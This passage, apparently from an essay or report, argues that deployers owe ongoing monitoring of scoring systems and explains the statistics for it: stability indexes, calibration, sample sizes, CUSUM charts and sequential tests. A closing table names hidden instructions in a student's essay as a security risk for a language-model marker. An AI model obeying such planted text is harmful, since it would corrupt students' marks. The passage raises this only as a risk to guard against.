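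Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. An employer must not reject people for their race, and may have to keep to criteria it has announced. Courts have duties of accuracy in criminal justice because so much is at stake. The same reasoning applies to many others who use scoring systems. A hospital owes its patients competent care, a school owes its pupils fair marks, and a benefits agency owes claimants what the law grants them. If their scores are wrong, they fail in duties they already had. The argument from the four premises therefore holds without additions for hospitals, schools and public agencies, but it needs further support for private lenders and employers.

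Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole line of work is a serious harm that needs a justification, and that a quirk in a scoring system does not provide one. Hiring managers have different quirks, so a person whom one manager rejects for a silly reason can try the next. If all of them buy the same system, she meets the same quirk everywhere.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested part of this idea on standard research datasets. Systems trained on the same data did fail the same people more often, but results for systems built on a shared model were mixed. The pymetrics records later provided data on real applicants. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% (0.418⁴) if each result had been independent at the average rejection rate. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected every time, compared with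 roughly one in 6,000 expected by chance. These comparisons are rough because some positions were stricter than others, but the study's own calculation accounts for that and also finds more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The jobs in the two datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Part of the difference may be that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in every application for most of a year.

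The rejections may have been correct. The study did not test whether the games predict how well people do a job, and good recruiters would also turn down an unsuitable person ten times. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many deciders share one algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used alone. Intuitively, a shared algorithm removes the chance that one employer will hire a good candidate whom another has misjudged.

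Repetition therefore gives private deployers a reason to check their scores, and it gives the provider a stronger one, because the provider can see when several employers reject the same people and no single employer can. But a well-maintained system that every employer used could still exclude the same people everywhere. Creel and Hellman would rather break up the uniformity, for example by adding some randomness to the decisions.

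### Reasons and appeals

People who are denied a loan or lose a benefit usually want to know why. Creel and Hellman give three benefits of telling them the reason. Doing so makes it harder to hide a decision based on forbidden grounds such as race, helps people do better next time, and lets them correct the facts. If a lender tells a woman that it refused her because of an earlier bankruptcy, and she has never been bankrupt, she can correct the error.

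A deployer that does not understand its system cannot give reasons of this kind, so this ground supports the requirement of understanding. It also supports measurement, but less directly. "We refused you because your score was low" is a good reason only if people with low scores default more often, so the lender has to keep checking that they do.

The right to contest a decision also protects the people a system gets wrong, who have a complaint even if it is right 99% of the time. In the Netherlands, in a case separate from DUO's, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led officials to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents, often on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to object. The government eventually resigned. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, counts this among the cases where the root cause was a lack of explanations and appeals, which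 a fairer algorithm would not have provided.

Wang and colleagues point out, however, that explaining decisions and reviewing appeals uses up much of the saving that made automation attractive. They found no satisfactory appeals process in any of the eight systems they examined. People also cannot appeal a decision they don't know about. The patient who never had a conversation about dying will not file a complaint, so a deployer cannot offer appeals in place of monitoring.

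### Who has to do the upkeep?

Under the four premises, the duty falls on the deployer because the deployer can monitor the system. A different tradition places it on whoever made the system or gains from it, just as the owner of a bridge has to keep it standing. Kellie Owens, who led the interview study, makes this case for medicine in The Hastings Center's *For Ethical Use of AI in Medicine, Don’t Overlook Maintenance and Repair*. She argues that hospitals and developers focus their ethical effort on launch, although everyone expects change in health care. Maintenance, she says, requires money, staff, a clear division of responsibility, and the involvement of patients as well as developers and clinicians. It also includes repairing the model and the harm it has done.

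The duty to repair harm goes further than the duty to search. A hospital that finds and fixes a faulty score has done what the four premises require, but on Owens's view it still owes something to the patients the score harmed.

An institution that never checks its system can later say it had no way of knowing about the harm, which Owens calls strategic ignorance. The maintenance argument also answers this excuse, because if owning a system includes maintaining it, not knowing is itself the failure. The interviews suggest why institutions so easily stay ignorant. A machine learning researcher thought that checking a deployed model was not a researcher's job, but that hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed to do it. A policy expert compared relying on the doctor to catch errors with taking every soccer player except the goalkeeper off the field.

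Latour's claim that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature fits this tradition well, but the Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton thinks it blames the wrong person. His *Love Your Scapegoats* rewrites the novel so that Frankenstein is only a nervous assistant to his chemistry professor, Waldman. Frankenstein runs away in horror, while Waldman is delighted with the monster, makes more and uses them to gain power. In Hamilton's view, the people who recoil are not the culprits, and those who stay to care for the monster and bring a code of ethics into the laboratory may only be giving in to Waldman.

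Hamilton was writing about environmental politics, but his objection also applies to hospitals and agencies. An analyst who patiently monitors a harmful score, with no power to stop it, may help the people who profit from it to keep it going. Hamilton still holds people responsible for what they make. He wants them to admit what they have done and make amends, and he thinks Frankenstein should have tamed the creature. His objection is about who owes the upkeep, and it is a good reason not to leave that duty to the most conscientious employee. But profit alone is a poor guide to who owes it, since DUO sold nothing and still owed its students a formula that worked. It makes more sense to assign the duty to those who can change the system and those who chose to use it, so the provider and the deployer usually share it.

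### A double standard?

Human assessors make mistakes too, and hardly anyone monitors them. In *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the economist Jason Collins imagines that algorithms have always made the important decisions and institutions are now starting to replace them with people. He demands that human judgment be unbiased, transparent, consistent and accurate before anyone relies on it, and finds that it fails every test. For instance, when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, their ratings correlated at only 0.63.

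Decades of research support him on accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well. By 1996 there were 136 such studies, and at most 5% favoured the clinician, according to Meehl's preface of that year, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. On transparency, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. Günther and Kasirzadeh disagree in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defending a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

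The evidence about human error is strong, but it is a poor argument for leaving machines unmonitored. Collins's case for algorithms rests partly on the claim that people regularly audit, review and modify them. A system that nobody checks lacks that advantage. In each of the studies in Meehl's tradition, researchers likewise checked a formula's predictions against what happened, so these studies cannot show how well a formula performs after running unobserved for ten years.

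There are also reasons to monitor a machine more closely than a person. A faulty model can affect far more people than a careless recruiter. A machine is also easier to test. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models to see what would have happened if each person had applied everywhere, a test nobody could run with 495 recruiters.

Collins is right that if only machines need monitoring, a deployer can avoid the cost by going back to unmonitored human judgement, which may leave the people concerned worse off. The duty should therefore cover the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Collins himself ends by asking for systematic review of human decisions.

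### Treating people alike

A fixed rule treats applicants with the same record the same way whenever they apply. If a lender raises its threshold in June, it may refuse someone in July who is identical on paper to a person it accepted in May. People can also plan around a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk, so parents can no longer tell when their child will be able to drive.

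But what treating people alike requires is not obvious. Creel and Hellman follow the legal scholar Peter Westen, who held that people are alike or unalike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but very different as basketball players. For a lender, two applicants are alike if they are equally likely to repay. When the relation between applicants' data and repayment changes, two people with the same data in different years may no longer be equally likely to repay, but a fixed formula will still treat them as alike.

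The consistency objection is still a good argument against frequent changes. A lender that moves its threshold after every bad month will often be reacting to chance, and two equally risky applicants will get different answers for no reason. People who have relied on a published rule may also have a claim to some notice. But measuring a system does not change anyone's score, so a deployer can measure often while making only rare adjustments, on dates announced in advance. If the system uses a language model that the provider can replace, the rule may change even when the deployer does nothing, and monitoring is how the deployer would find out.

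### Should some predictions be made at all?

Wang and colleagues object to what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future in order to make a decision about that person. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and closely examined eight, including COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They describe seven flaws and find at least partial evidence of all seven in each of the eight. In their 2023 draft, they conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. In the abstract of the published version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), they say more mildly that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

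Monitoring can reveal some of these flaws. Courts in many parts of the United States use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. In some of those places, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, and the courts detained too many people as a result. Comparing predicted and observed rates would reveal the difference.

Other flaws would not appear on any chart. A model that predicts arrests accurately may be predicting where the police patrol rather than who commits crimes. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out but be unable to help because she is moving to another city. Even a perfectly accurate prediction does not settle whether a court should lock people up for what they might do.

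Careful monitoring may make such a system look respectable. Narayanan, who co-wrote the earlier paper, thinks something like this has happened in hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan calls the attention to fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the tool itself only hides that employers do not know how to choose people. He admits it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform.

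A deployer that audits a system only for bias can end up protecting a useless product, whereas testing whether the scores predict anything can lead to its withdrawal. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis tool after the 2021 study and a series of news reports, and Wang and colleagues mention other systems that closed after their real performance became public. However, researchers and journalists did this testing and reporting, not the deployers, which is uncomfortable for the norm that deployers owe continued attention.

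An organisation that uses a scoring system therefore has a duty to monitor it, but careful monitoring cannot justify a prediction the organisation ought not to make. The critique of predictive optimization also covers fewer systems than the duty to monitor does. DUO's designers wrote their formula by hand, and automated essay marking imitates past human marks without predicting anyone's future, so neither counts as predictive optimization, though both need monitoring. Where the critique does apply, Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives, including simple categories and partial lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. DUO's later random selection of students was close to a lottery.

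### A quiz, a loan and a sepsis alarm

The attention owed to people being scored varies by system. Wang and colleagues propose four factors that affect how much justification a system needs: how severe the consequences are, whether people can go elsewhere, whether the system imposes burdens or provides opportunities, and whether the deployer is a public body. These factors also affect how much monitoring is owed, as do the number of people scored and whether anyone can undo an error.

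If a fault harms r people a month and nobody notices it for T months, it harms r × T people. Suppose a deployer checks its system every m months, each check is certain to find the fault, and the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment. Then T averages m/2. A fault that harms 20 people a month would harm 120 people on average before a yearly check finds it, and 10 before a monthly check does. Real checks sometimes miss faults, so the true numbers would be higher.

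What 120 errors amount to depends on the system:

| | Practice quiz | Loan refusal | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A few minutes, some confusion | A lost home or business, or a dearer loan | Possibly death, if staff also miss the signs |
| Can the person see it? | Often, by checking the answer | Rarely | Almost never |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, at once | Partly, by reopening the case | Often not |
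| Reasonable duty | Fix errors that pupils report, look at the results now and then | Regular checks, and a second look at past refusals when one finds a fault | Frequent checks, and a person who can switch it off at any hour |

Whether a mistake can be reversed affects what kind of attention people are owed, as well as how much. A lender that finds a fault after a year can write to the 120 applicants and offer to reconsider, so it has to keep good records and be willing to review past decisions. A hospital cannot make the same offer to patients its alarm missed, so it has to find the fault quickly. A single false alarm is less serious than a missed patient, but nurses who hear too many learn to ignore the true ones.

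The more people a system scores, the weaker the excuse that monitoring is too expensive, because checking a model that scores a million people costs little more than checking one that scores ten thousand. A small clinic may see too few cases to detect a fault, so the provider, who can pool cases from many clinics, is responsible for more of the search. The loan example also becomes more serious if every lender in town buys the same score, because a refused applicant can no longer go elsewhere.

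The practice quiz needs almost no attention as long as pupils use it only for practice. But a teacher may start using the results to sort pupils into ability groups. A wrong mark can then hold a child back for a year, even though the questions and the marking haven't changed. Someone therefore has to keep track of what people are using even the most harmless score for.

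## What should be measured, and how is a real change told from chance?

Monitoring a score requires regular figures, and banks were among the first to collect them routinely. Credit scoring was more than 50 years old when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). Its examiners had found banks whose staff lacked the training to monitor their scores and whose computer systems made tracking difficult. The OCC asked for regular written reports of two kinds, front-end and back-end. The OCC (2026) has since withdrawn this guidance, but the division is useful for any scoring system.

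### Who applies, and who pays back

Front-end checks use what a bank knows when a person applies. Staff compare current applicants with the development sample, the people whose records the developers used to build the model. They first compare the distribution of scores, then each characteristic, such as income or existing debt.

In an example from the slides of an OCC workshop (2006), 25.4% of borrowers in the development sample spent less than 5% of their income on debt, but only 7.3% of recent borrowers did. The share spending between 12% and 20% had risen from 10.2% to 28.1%. The model gave fewer points to people with heavier debts, so the average score fell by 8 points. On that scale, every 20 points double the odds of repayment, so the drop raises the expected share of bad loans from about 5% to a little over 6%. The bank can calculate this before any new borrower misses a payment,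 provided the points still reflect risk accurately.

Back-end checks use the repayment records of the people the bank accepted to test whether the points are still right. Staff count how many borrowers in each score range fell behind with payments, and follow the loans made in each period as a group. These checks are slow, because a borrower's creditworthiness normally doesn't become apparent until 18 to 24 months after the loan begins. They also leave out everyone the bank refused.

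Banks also need to know how often staff depart from the score. The OCC defined separate rates for the two directions:

- high-side override rate = applicants refused despite a score above the cutoff / all applicants above the cutoff
- low-side override rate = applicants accepted despite a score below the cutoff / all applicants below the cutoff

If 1,000 applicants score above the cutoff and staff refuse 50 of them, the high-side override rate is 5%. The OCC placed override reports with the back-end checks because a bank should find out how overridden loans turn out, but the bank can count the overrides at once. A rising rate may mean that staff know something important that the model leaves out, or that they are ignoring a good model. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter from a 2007 manual for American bank examiners, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cutoff.

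The back-end figures need careful reading, because a bank can lose more money than it expected even when its model predicts well. The OCC described banks that mailed loan offers to people in a chosen range of scores. Losses far exceeded the projection because people with weaker scores accepted the offer much more often than people with stronger ones. Borrowers at each score still performed much as the model had predicted.

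A model can also still rank people correctly after the risk at each score has changed. In another of the OCC's examples, a score of 200 used to mean 60 good accounts for each bad one and now means 30. The share of bad accounts has roughly doubled at every score, but people with higher scores are still safer by the same proportion. The bank can respond by raising its cutoff. If the odds also rise less steeply with the score than they used to, the model has become worse at separating good accounts from bad ones, and a new cutoff will not fix that.

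For cases like these, the OCC recommended keeping a log of events that might affect lending, such as a new marketing strategy. Many banks did not keep one. Without it, an analyst who sees a jump in March may be unable to find out what the bank changed in February.

### The core measures

Most monitoring of scoring systems uses a handful of measures. In the formulas below, q is the share of people in a score band when the system was developed, and P is the share in that band now. A false positive is a person the system flags who does not have the outcome, and a false negative is a person the system does not flag who does have it.

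| Measure | Formula | Needs outcomes? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q), over all bands | No | Whether any score is wrong |
| Calibration ratio | Number of outcomes / sum of predicted risks | Yes | Errors that cancel out |
| AUC | (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × ties) / all pairs | Yes | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| False positive rate | False positives / everyone without the outcome | Yes | People the system fails to flag |
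| False negative rate | False negatives / everyone with the outcome | Yes | People it flags wrongly |

For the AUC, a pair is one person who had the outcome and one who did not. The pair is ordered correctly if the person who had the outcome has the higher score.

An example with four borrowers shows how the measures differ. The model gave risks of 30% and 10% to the two who defaulted, and 20% and 5% to the two who repaid. In three of the four pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the defaulter had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 0.75. The predicted risks add up to 0.65 defaults and there were 2, so the calibration ratio (actual defaults divided by predicted defaults) is about 3. If the lender flags everyone with a risk of 15% or more, it misses one of the two defaulters and wrongly flags one of the two who repaid.

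Now suppose an update doubles every predicted risk. The borrowers stay in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.75. But the calibration ratio falls to about 1.5, and the lender flags both defaulters, so its false negative rate drops from 50% to zero.

The calibration ratio needs checking within score bands as well as overall, because predicted risks that are too high for some people and too low for others can cancel out. The FDIC's manual gives the example of a score at which 1 in 20 borrowers is expected to turn out bad, but 5 in 20 do. The bank should then adjust the predicted rate for that score.

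No single value of a statistic makes every system good enough; as the OCC's workshop slides put it, "There is no magic number". The most important measure depends on what people do with the score. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) examines three hospital uses and argues that a sepsis alarm should be judged by how many patients it misses at a fixed rate of alarms. The rate has to be fixed because a hospital can always miss fewer patients by flagging more.

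Each of these measures can be calculated for a subgroup using only its members. To compare two subgroups, Roy and colleagues take the difference in false negative rates or the difference in false positive rates, whichever is larger. These rates can depend on very few people. If a subgroup makes up 5% of 10,000 patients and 4% of its members have the outcome, its false negative rate is based on 20 people, and each additional missed patient raises it by 5 percentage points.

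### A stability index worked through

The population stability index is the most widely used check on whether the people being scored have changed. Suppose a lender's four score bands each held 25% of applicants when the scoring system was developed, and now hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

| Band | Then (q) | Now (P) | P − q | ln(P / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
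| 2 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Total | | | | | 0.133 |

Every band that grows or shrinks adds to the total, because the two factors always have the same sign. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. This lender's 0.133 therefore counts as a small change, though its lowest or highest band has grown by more than half.

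These cutoffs are rules of thumb and don't account for how many people the lender scored. With 40 applicants, the shares in the example correspond to 16, 10, 8 and 6 people. If nothing had changed, counts at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. With 10,000 applicants, chance could not plausibly produce the same shares. Chance also tends to raise the index more when there are more bands. If a band that used to hold people is now empty, the index becomes infinite.

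Testing for statistical significance instead creates the opposite problem, because it flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender with 100,000 customers whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. By a standard test, a difference this large would have a 0.15% probability if nothing had changed, so the change is almost certainly real. But it is too small to matter, with a stability index of only 0.0001. A large bank would find too many significant changes to investigate them all.

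Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap as a figure that managers can understand. It is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the worked example it is 25 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 85%, so 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old distribution.

A high index does not prove that anyone received a wrong score. If a lender starts advertising to students, its applicants change, but the model may still predict their repayments correctly. The same value could also occur when scores have become misleading. In a hypothetical example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a model deducts points from people with several recent credit enquiries. If a new lender entered the market and ran an enquiry on everybody, the model would score customers as riskier although they had not changed. The index cannot distinguish these two cases, so someone has to find out why it moved.

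A low index does not prove that the system is safe either. If the relation between the data and the outcome changes while the applicants stay the same, the index stays at zero. Changes in two characteristics can also offset each other in the total score, so lenders also calculate the index for each characteristic.

### How many cases does it take?

In a small group, a doubling of the bad-account rate can easily happen by chance. The FDIC gives an example of 5 bad accounts in 20. If the true rate were still 1 in 20, a group of 20 borrowers would contain five or more bad accounts about once in 400 times, so five would be strong evidence of a change. But two or more would occur about one time in four, even though two in 20 is double the expected rate.

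A deployer can work out in advance how many cases it has to check. Suppose a system's error rate was 5% at launch, and the deployer wants to notice if it rises to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate has not changed (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate really is 8% (the power). With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, the usual formula is

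n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The formula gives about 480 cases for a rise from 5% to 8%, and in each case somebody must compare the score with the outcome. This assumes the 5% is known. If the deployer has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each period needs about 1,060 cases, which is another reason to measure carefully at launch. With the 5% known, detecting a rise half as large, from 5% to 6.5%, takes about 1,800 cases, nearly four times the 480 needed for the larger rise.

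The deployer needs 480 cases from each subgroup it wants to examine separately. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the population and the deployer picks cases at random, it has to check roughly 9,500 to find that many (477, the unrounded figure, divided by 0.05). Few organisations will pay for that. It is cheaper to draw 480 cases directly from the subgroup and give them less weight when calculating the average for everyone. This works only if the deployer knows who belongs to the subgroup, and DUO's files did not record students' origins. It also fails if the subgroup has only 200 members. The deployer must then collect cases over several years or combine its own with those of other deployers.

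A finding of no significant difference for a small subgroup is therefore very weak evidence of how the system treats its members. Roy and colleagues tested this on simulated patients, with known differences built in. They compared subgroups along 15 lines, such as income, housing and insurance, for 16 diseases. The number of diseases with a statistically significant difference was only loosely related to the size of the difference (rank correlation 0.56). When they divided each difference by the smallest one the test could have detected, the correlation rose to 0.78. An auditor who lists only the significant differences will therefore tend to list the groups with many members. A better report gives the smallest difference that the test could have detected.

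The OCC wanted banks that made many loans to report quarterly or even monthly, but accepted that smaller banks might need 6 to 12 months, or longer, to collect enough loans for a valid analysis.

### Twelve looks a year

Checking more often creates a further difficulty. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If a deployer runs twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

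1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

A monitoring team that tests ten subgroups each month runs 120 tests a year, and at the conventional 5% significance level at least one false alarm is practically certain. Staff who investigate several false alarms and find nothing may stop investigating.

The simplest remedy is to make each month's test stricter. Dividing 5% by 12 gives a level of about 0.42% for each month, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%. But the deployer then needs about 810 checked cases a month instead of 480 to have the same chance of noticing a rise to 8%. The calculation also has to start again each year, and software that tests after every new case needs an even stricter level because it runs more tests.

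*Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common monitoring method on systems where one language model grades the output of another. After every observation, the method compares the latest stretch of results with a baseline at the 5% level, without correcting for repeated testing. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs. When something did change, the method appeared to detect it quickly, but partly because it had often raised its alarm before the change happened.

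### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories met this problem long before software did, and their answer was the control chart. Suppose a hospital checks 200 scores a month and the error rate at launch was 5%, or 10 errors a month. By chance alone, the monthly rate will vary with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.5 percentage points

The hospital sets a threshold three standard errors above the baseline, at 9.6%, and investigates any month above it, meaning 20 errors or more. If the true rate hasn't changed, chance alone produces such a month about once in 30 years. But if the true rate rises to 8%, each month has only an 18% chance of crossing the threshold, so the hospital takes nearly six months on average to detect the change.

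The chart is slow because it treats each month by itself and forgets the ones before. Several slightly bad months in a row are stronger evidence than any of them alone. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up:

1. Choose a reference value between the normal number of errors and the number that would be worrying. Here those are 10 and 16, so the reference is 13.
2. Each month, add the number of errors to the running total and subtract 13.
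3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero, so that good months do not build up credit that could hide a later change.
4. Investigate when the total reaches a limit, here 9.

In the following example, the error rate rises from about 5% to about 8% after the third month.

| Month | Errors in 200 checks | Error rate | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.0% | 0 |
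| 4 | 15 | 7.5% | 2 |
| 5 | 17 | 8.5% | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 7.0% | 7 |
| 7 | 18 | 9.0% | 12, alarm |

No month comes near the control chart's line at 20 errors, but the CUSUM passes its limit in the fourth month after the change. With these settings, the CUSUM takes about three and a half months on average to detect a rise to 8%, and it gives a false alarm about once in 40 years. It detects a lasting change of this size sooner than the simple chart does, and it gives fewer false alarms. Either chart would show a sudden jump to 25% within a month.

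The limit sets the balance between false alarms and delay in detecting real changes. Engineers describe this balance by the average run length, the average time until an alarm, which should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), the traditional practice is to fix the average run length for when nothing is wrong, then see how quickly the chart catches changes of different sizes. This is rarely possible with newer charts based on machine learning.

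A CUSUM can follow any of the core measures. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses one to track the share of cancers that a system finds in particular groups of women, with a separate running total for each direction of change. Hospitals can adjust the chart for risk by comparing each death with the patient's predicted chance of dying, so that a surgeon does not set off an alarm just by taking on sicker patients. Statisticians later applied a related method to deaths among patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them, and to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using both methods in medical AI to track how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge in the cases they audit.

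The weak point is the limit, which has to suit the population. Roy and colleagues ran CUSUM charts on differences between subgroups in their simulated patients. Whether a chart missed a real shift or gave a false alarm depended far more on which simulated set of patients it monitored than on the disease. A hospital that copies a limit from another hospital, or from the provider's manual, may get many more false alarms than the manual states. It should first run the chart on its own past records from a period without known problems.

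### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm, even with a well-chosen limit. Some newer tests cap the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often anyone checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Take the error rate of 5% again, and start with one unit of evidence. After each checked case, multiply it by the probability of the result if the rate were 8%, divided by its probability at 5%:

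- for an error, multiply by 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6
- for a correct score, multiply by 0.92 / 0.95 = 0.968

If the true rate is still 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the evidence ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The deployer can check the evidence after every case, or stop and start whenever it likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites a proof that any valid method of continuous monitoring must have a structure of this kind at its core.

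With 200 cases a month, an ordinary month with 10 errors multiplies the evidence by about 0.25, and a month with 16 errors multiplies it by about 5. Two months with 16 errors each raise the evidence from 1 to about 25, which is enough for an alarm.

But that assumes the trouble begins on the first day. After a normal year, the evidence has shrunk to less than a ten-millionth, and it would take another year of bad months to reach 20. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, avoids this by starting a new bet with each observation and adding up all the bets, giving later ones smaller weights. The weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds. Detecting a late change takes stronger evidence, but that evidence no longer has to offset all the good months before it.

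Farran's method also does not require the new error rate to be specified in advance. For each case, it records where the outcome fell within the model's predicted range, then ranks that position among the earlier ones. As long as the model's calibration is stable, each new result is equally likely to take any rank. If results start to cluster in certain ranks, the method bets on those ranks, and the evidence of a change grows.

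In 10,000 simulated runs, this method gave a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the others. On average, it needed 77 observations to detect an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in only some kinds of cases and then spread. Four of the seven older detectors gave false alarms in at least 90% of runs, though Farran used their default settings and careful tuning might have helped. Another older detector, ADWIN, did better than the new method on every count, giving false alarms in 0.9% of runs and needing 27 observations for the abrupt change. It has no guarantee over an unlimited period, but a deployer that plans to replace its system in two years might reasonably prefer it.

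Because it looks only for changes, the method misses original faults, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves.

Guarantees also help only against false alarms from chance, and a deployer needs to know what kind of change it has found. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates the level of risk from the model's ability to tell people apart, much as the OCC did with its curves:

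log-odds of the outcome = α + β × predicted log-odds

A perfectly calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1. If α changes, everyone's risk has moved in the same direction, and the bank can correct the predictions by a constant. If β falls, the scores separate people less well, and someone has to examine the model itself. Xu's test for β depends on which borrowers had the outcome, not how many, so a general rise in the number cannot trigger it.

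Xu tried this on a sample of 1.3 million American mortgages from Freddie Mac, a large mortgage finance company, using models that predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, and the predicted level of early repayment is suddenly too low. From 2016 to 2025, the test for the level raised an alarm both for a model retrained each year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main test for β, which checks for a fall below a set limit, raised no alarm for either model. A more sensitive test found that the old model's β had dropped by April 2018.

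Xu also simulated the monthly AUC with β held constant, using the real borrowers and the real number of early repayments in each month. The simulation reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC between 2004 and 2015, with an uncertainty range of 57% to 100%. Most of the ups and downs apparently came from chance and from changes in who held a mortgage and how many repaid early. A manager who investigated each dip would usually have found nothing wrong with the model.

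### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, usually that cases are independent or at least that their order does not matter. Real cases often violate these assumptions. Patients in the same week may have the same virus, and borrowers in the same town may lose their jobs when one factory closes. Bad results then come in clusters, and a test that treats each one as separate evidence overstates the strength of the evidence.

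*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that detectors of this type, run on real streams of forecasts, raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. Switching detectors did not help, because the data violated an assumption they all relied on. The alarms also triggered automatic corrections, and those corrections damaged the forecasts.

These methods can still work. In *Who Drifted*, a test of the same family gave false alarms in only about 3% of runs and caught nearly all of the changes on one dataset and at least 83% on the other. But a deployer should not assume that the textbook false-alarm rate of 5% will hold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* recommends publishing the number of alarms a detector raises on clean data next to any claim about its guarantee. A deployer can run the same count on its own records before relying on a detector, and have a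 person review any alarm before anything changes.

Even when an alarm is correct, the change it detects may be harmless. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a recent approach that reacts only to shifts that worsen the system's performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate tests for a change in the data and a fall in performance. This matches the old division in banking, where a front-end change was a reason to look more closely and a back-end change was a reason to act.

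### Six categories, few proven methods

A system in use can go wrong in ways that error rates and calibration don't measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, sets out six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply them to a university that uses a language model to mark essays.

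| Category | What it covers | Example for automated marking |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Agreement with human marks |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Essays that come back without a mark |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether it is transparent to them | Teachers who stop reading the essays |
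| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Hidden instructions to the model in a student's text |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and rules | Records that the university must keep |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects further downstream | Students who all learn to write for the machine |

Nearly all the measures in the credit tradition fall under functionality. A university could find that its automated marks agree very closely with human marks and still miss a trick that students use to raise their marks.

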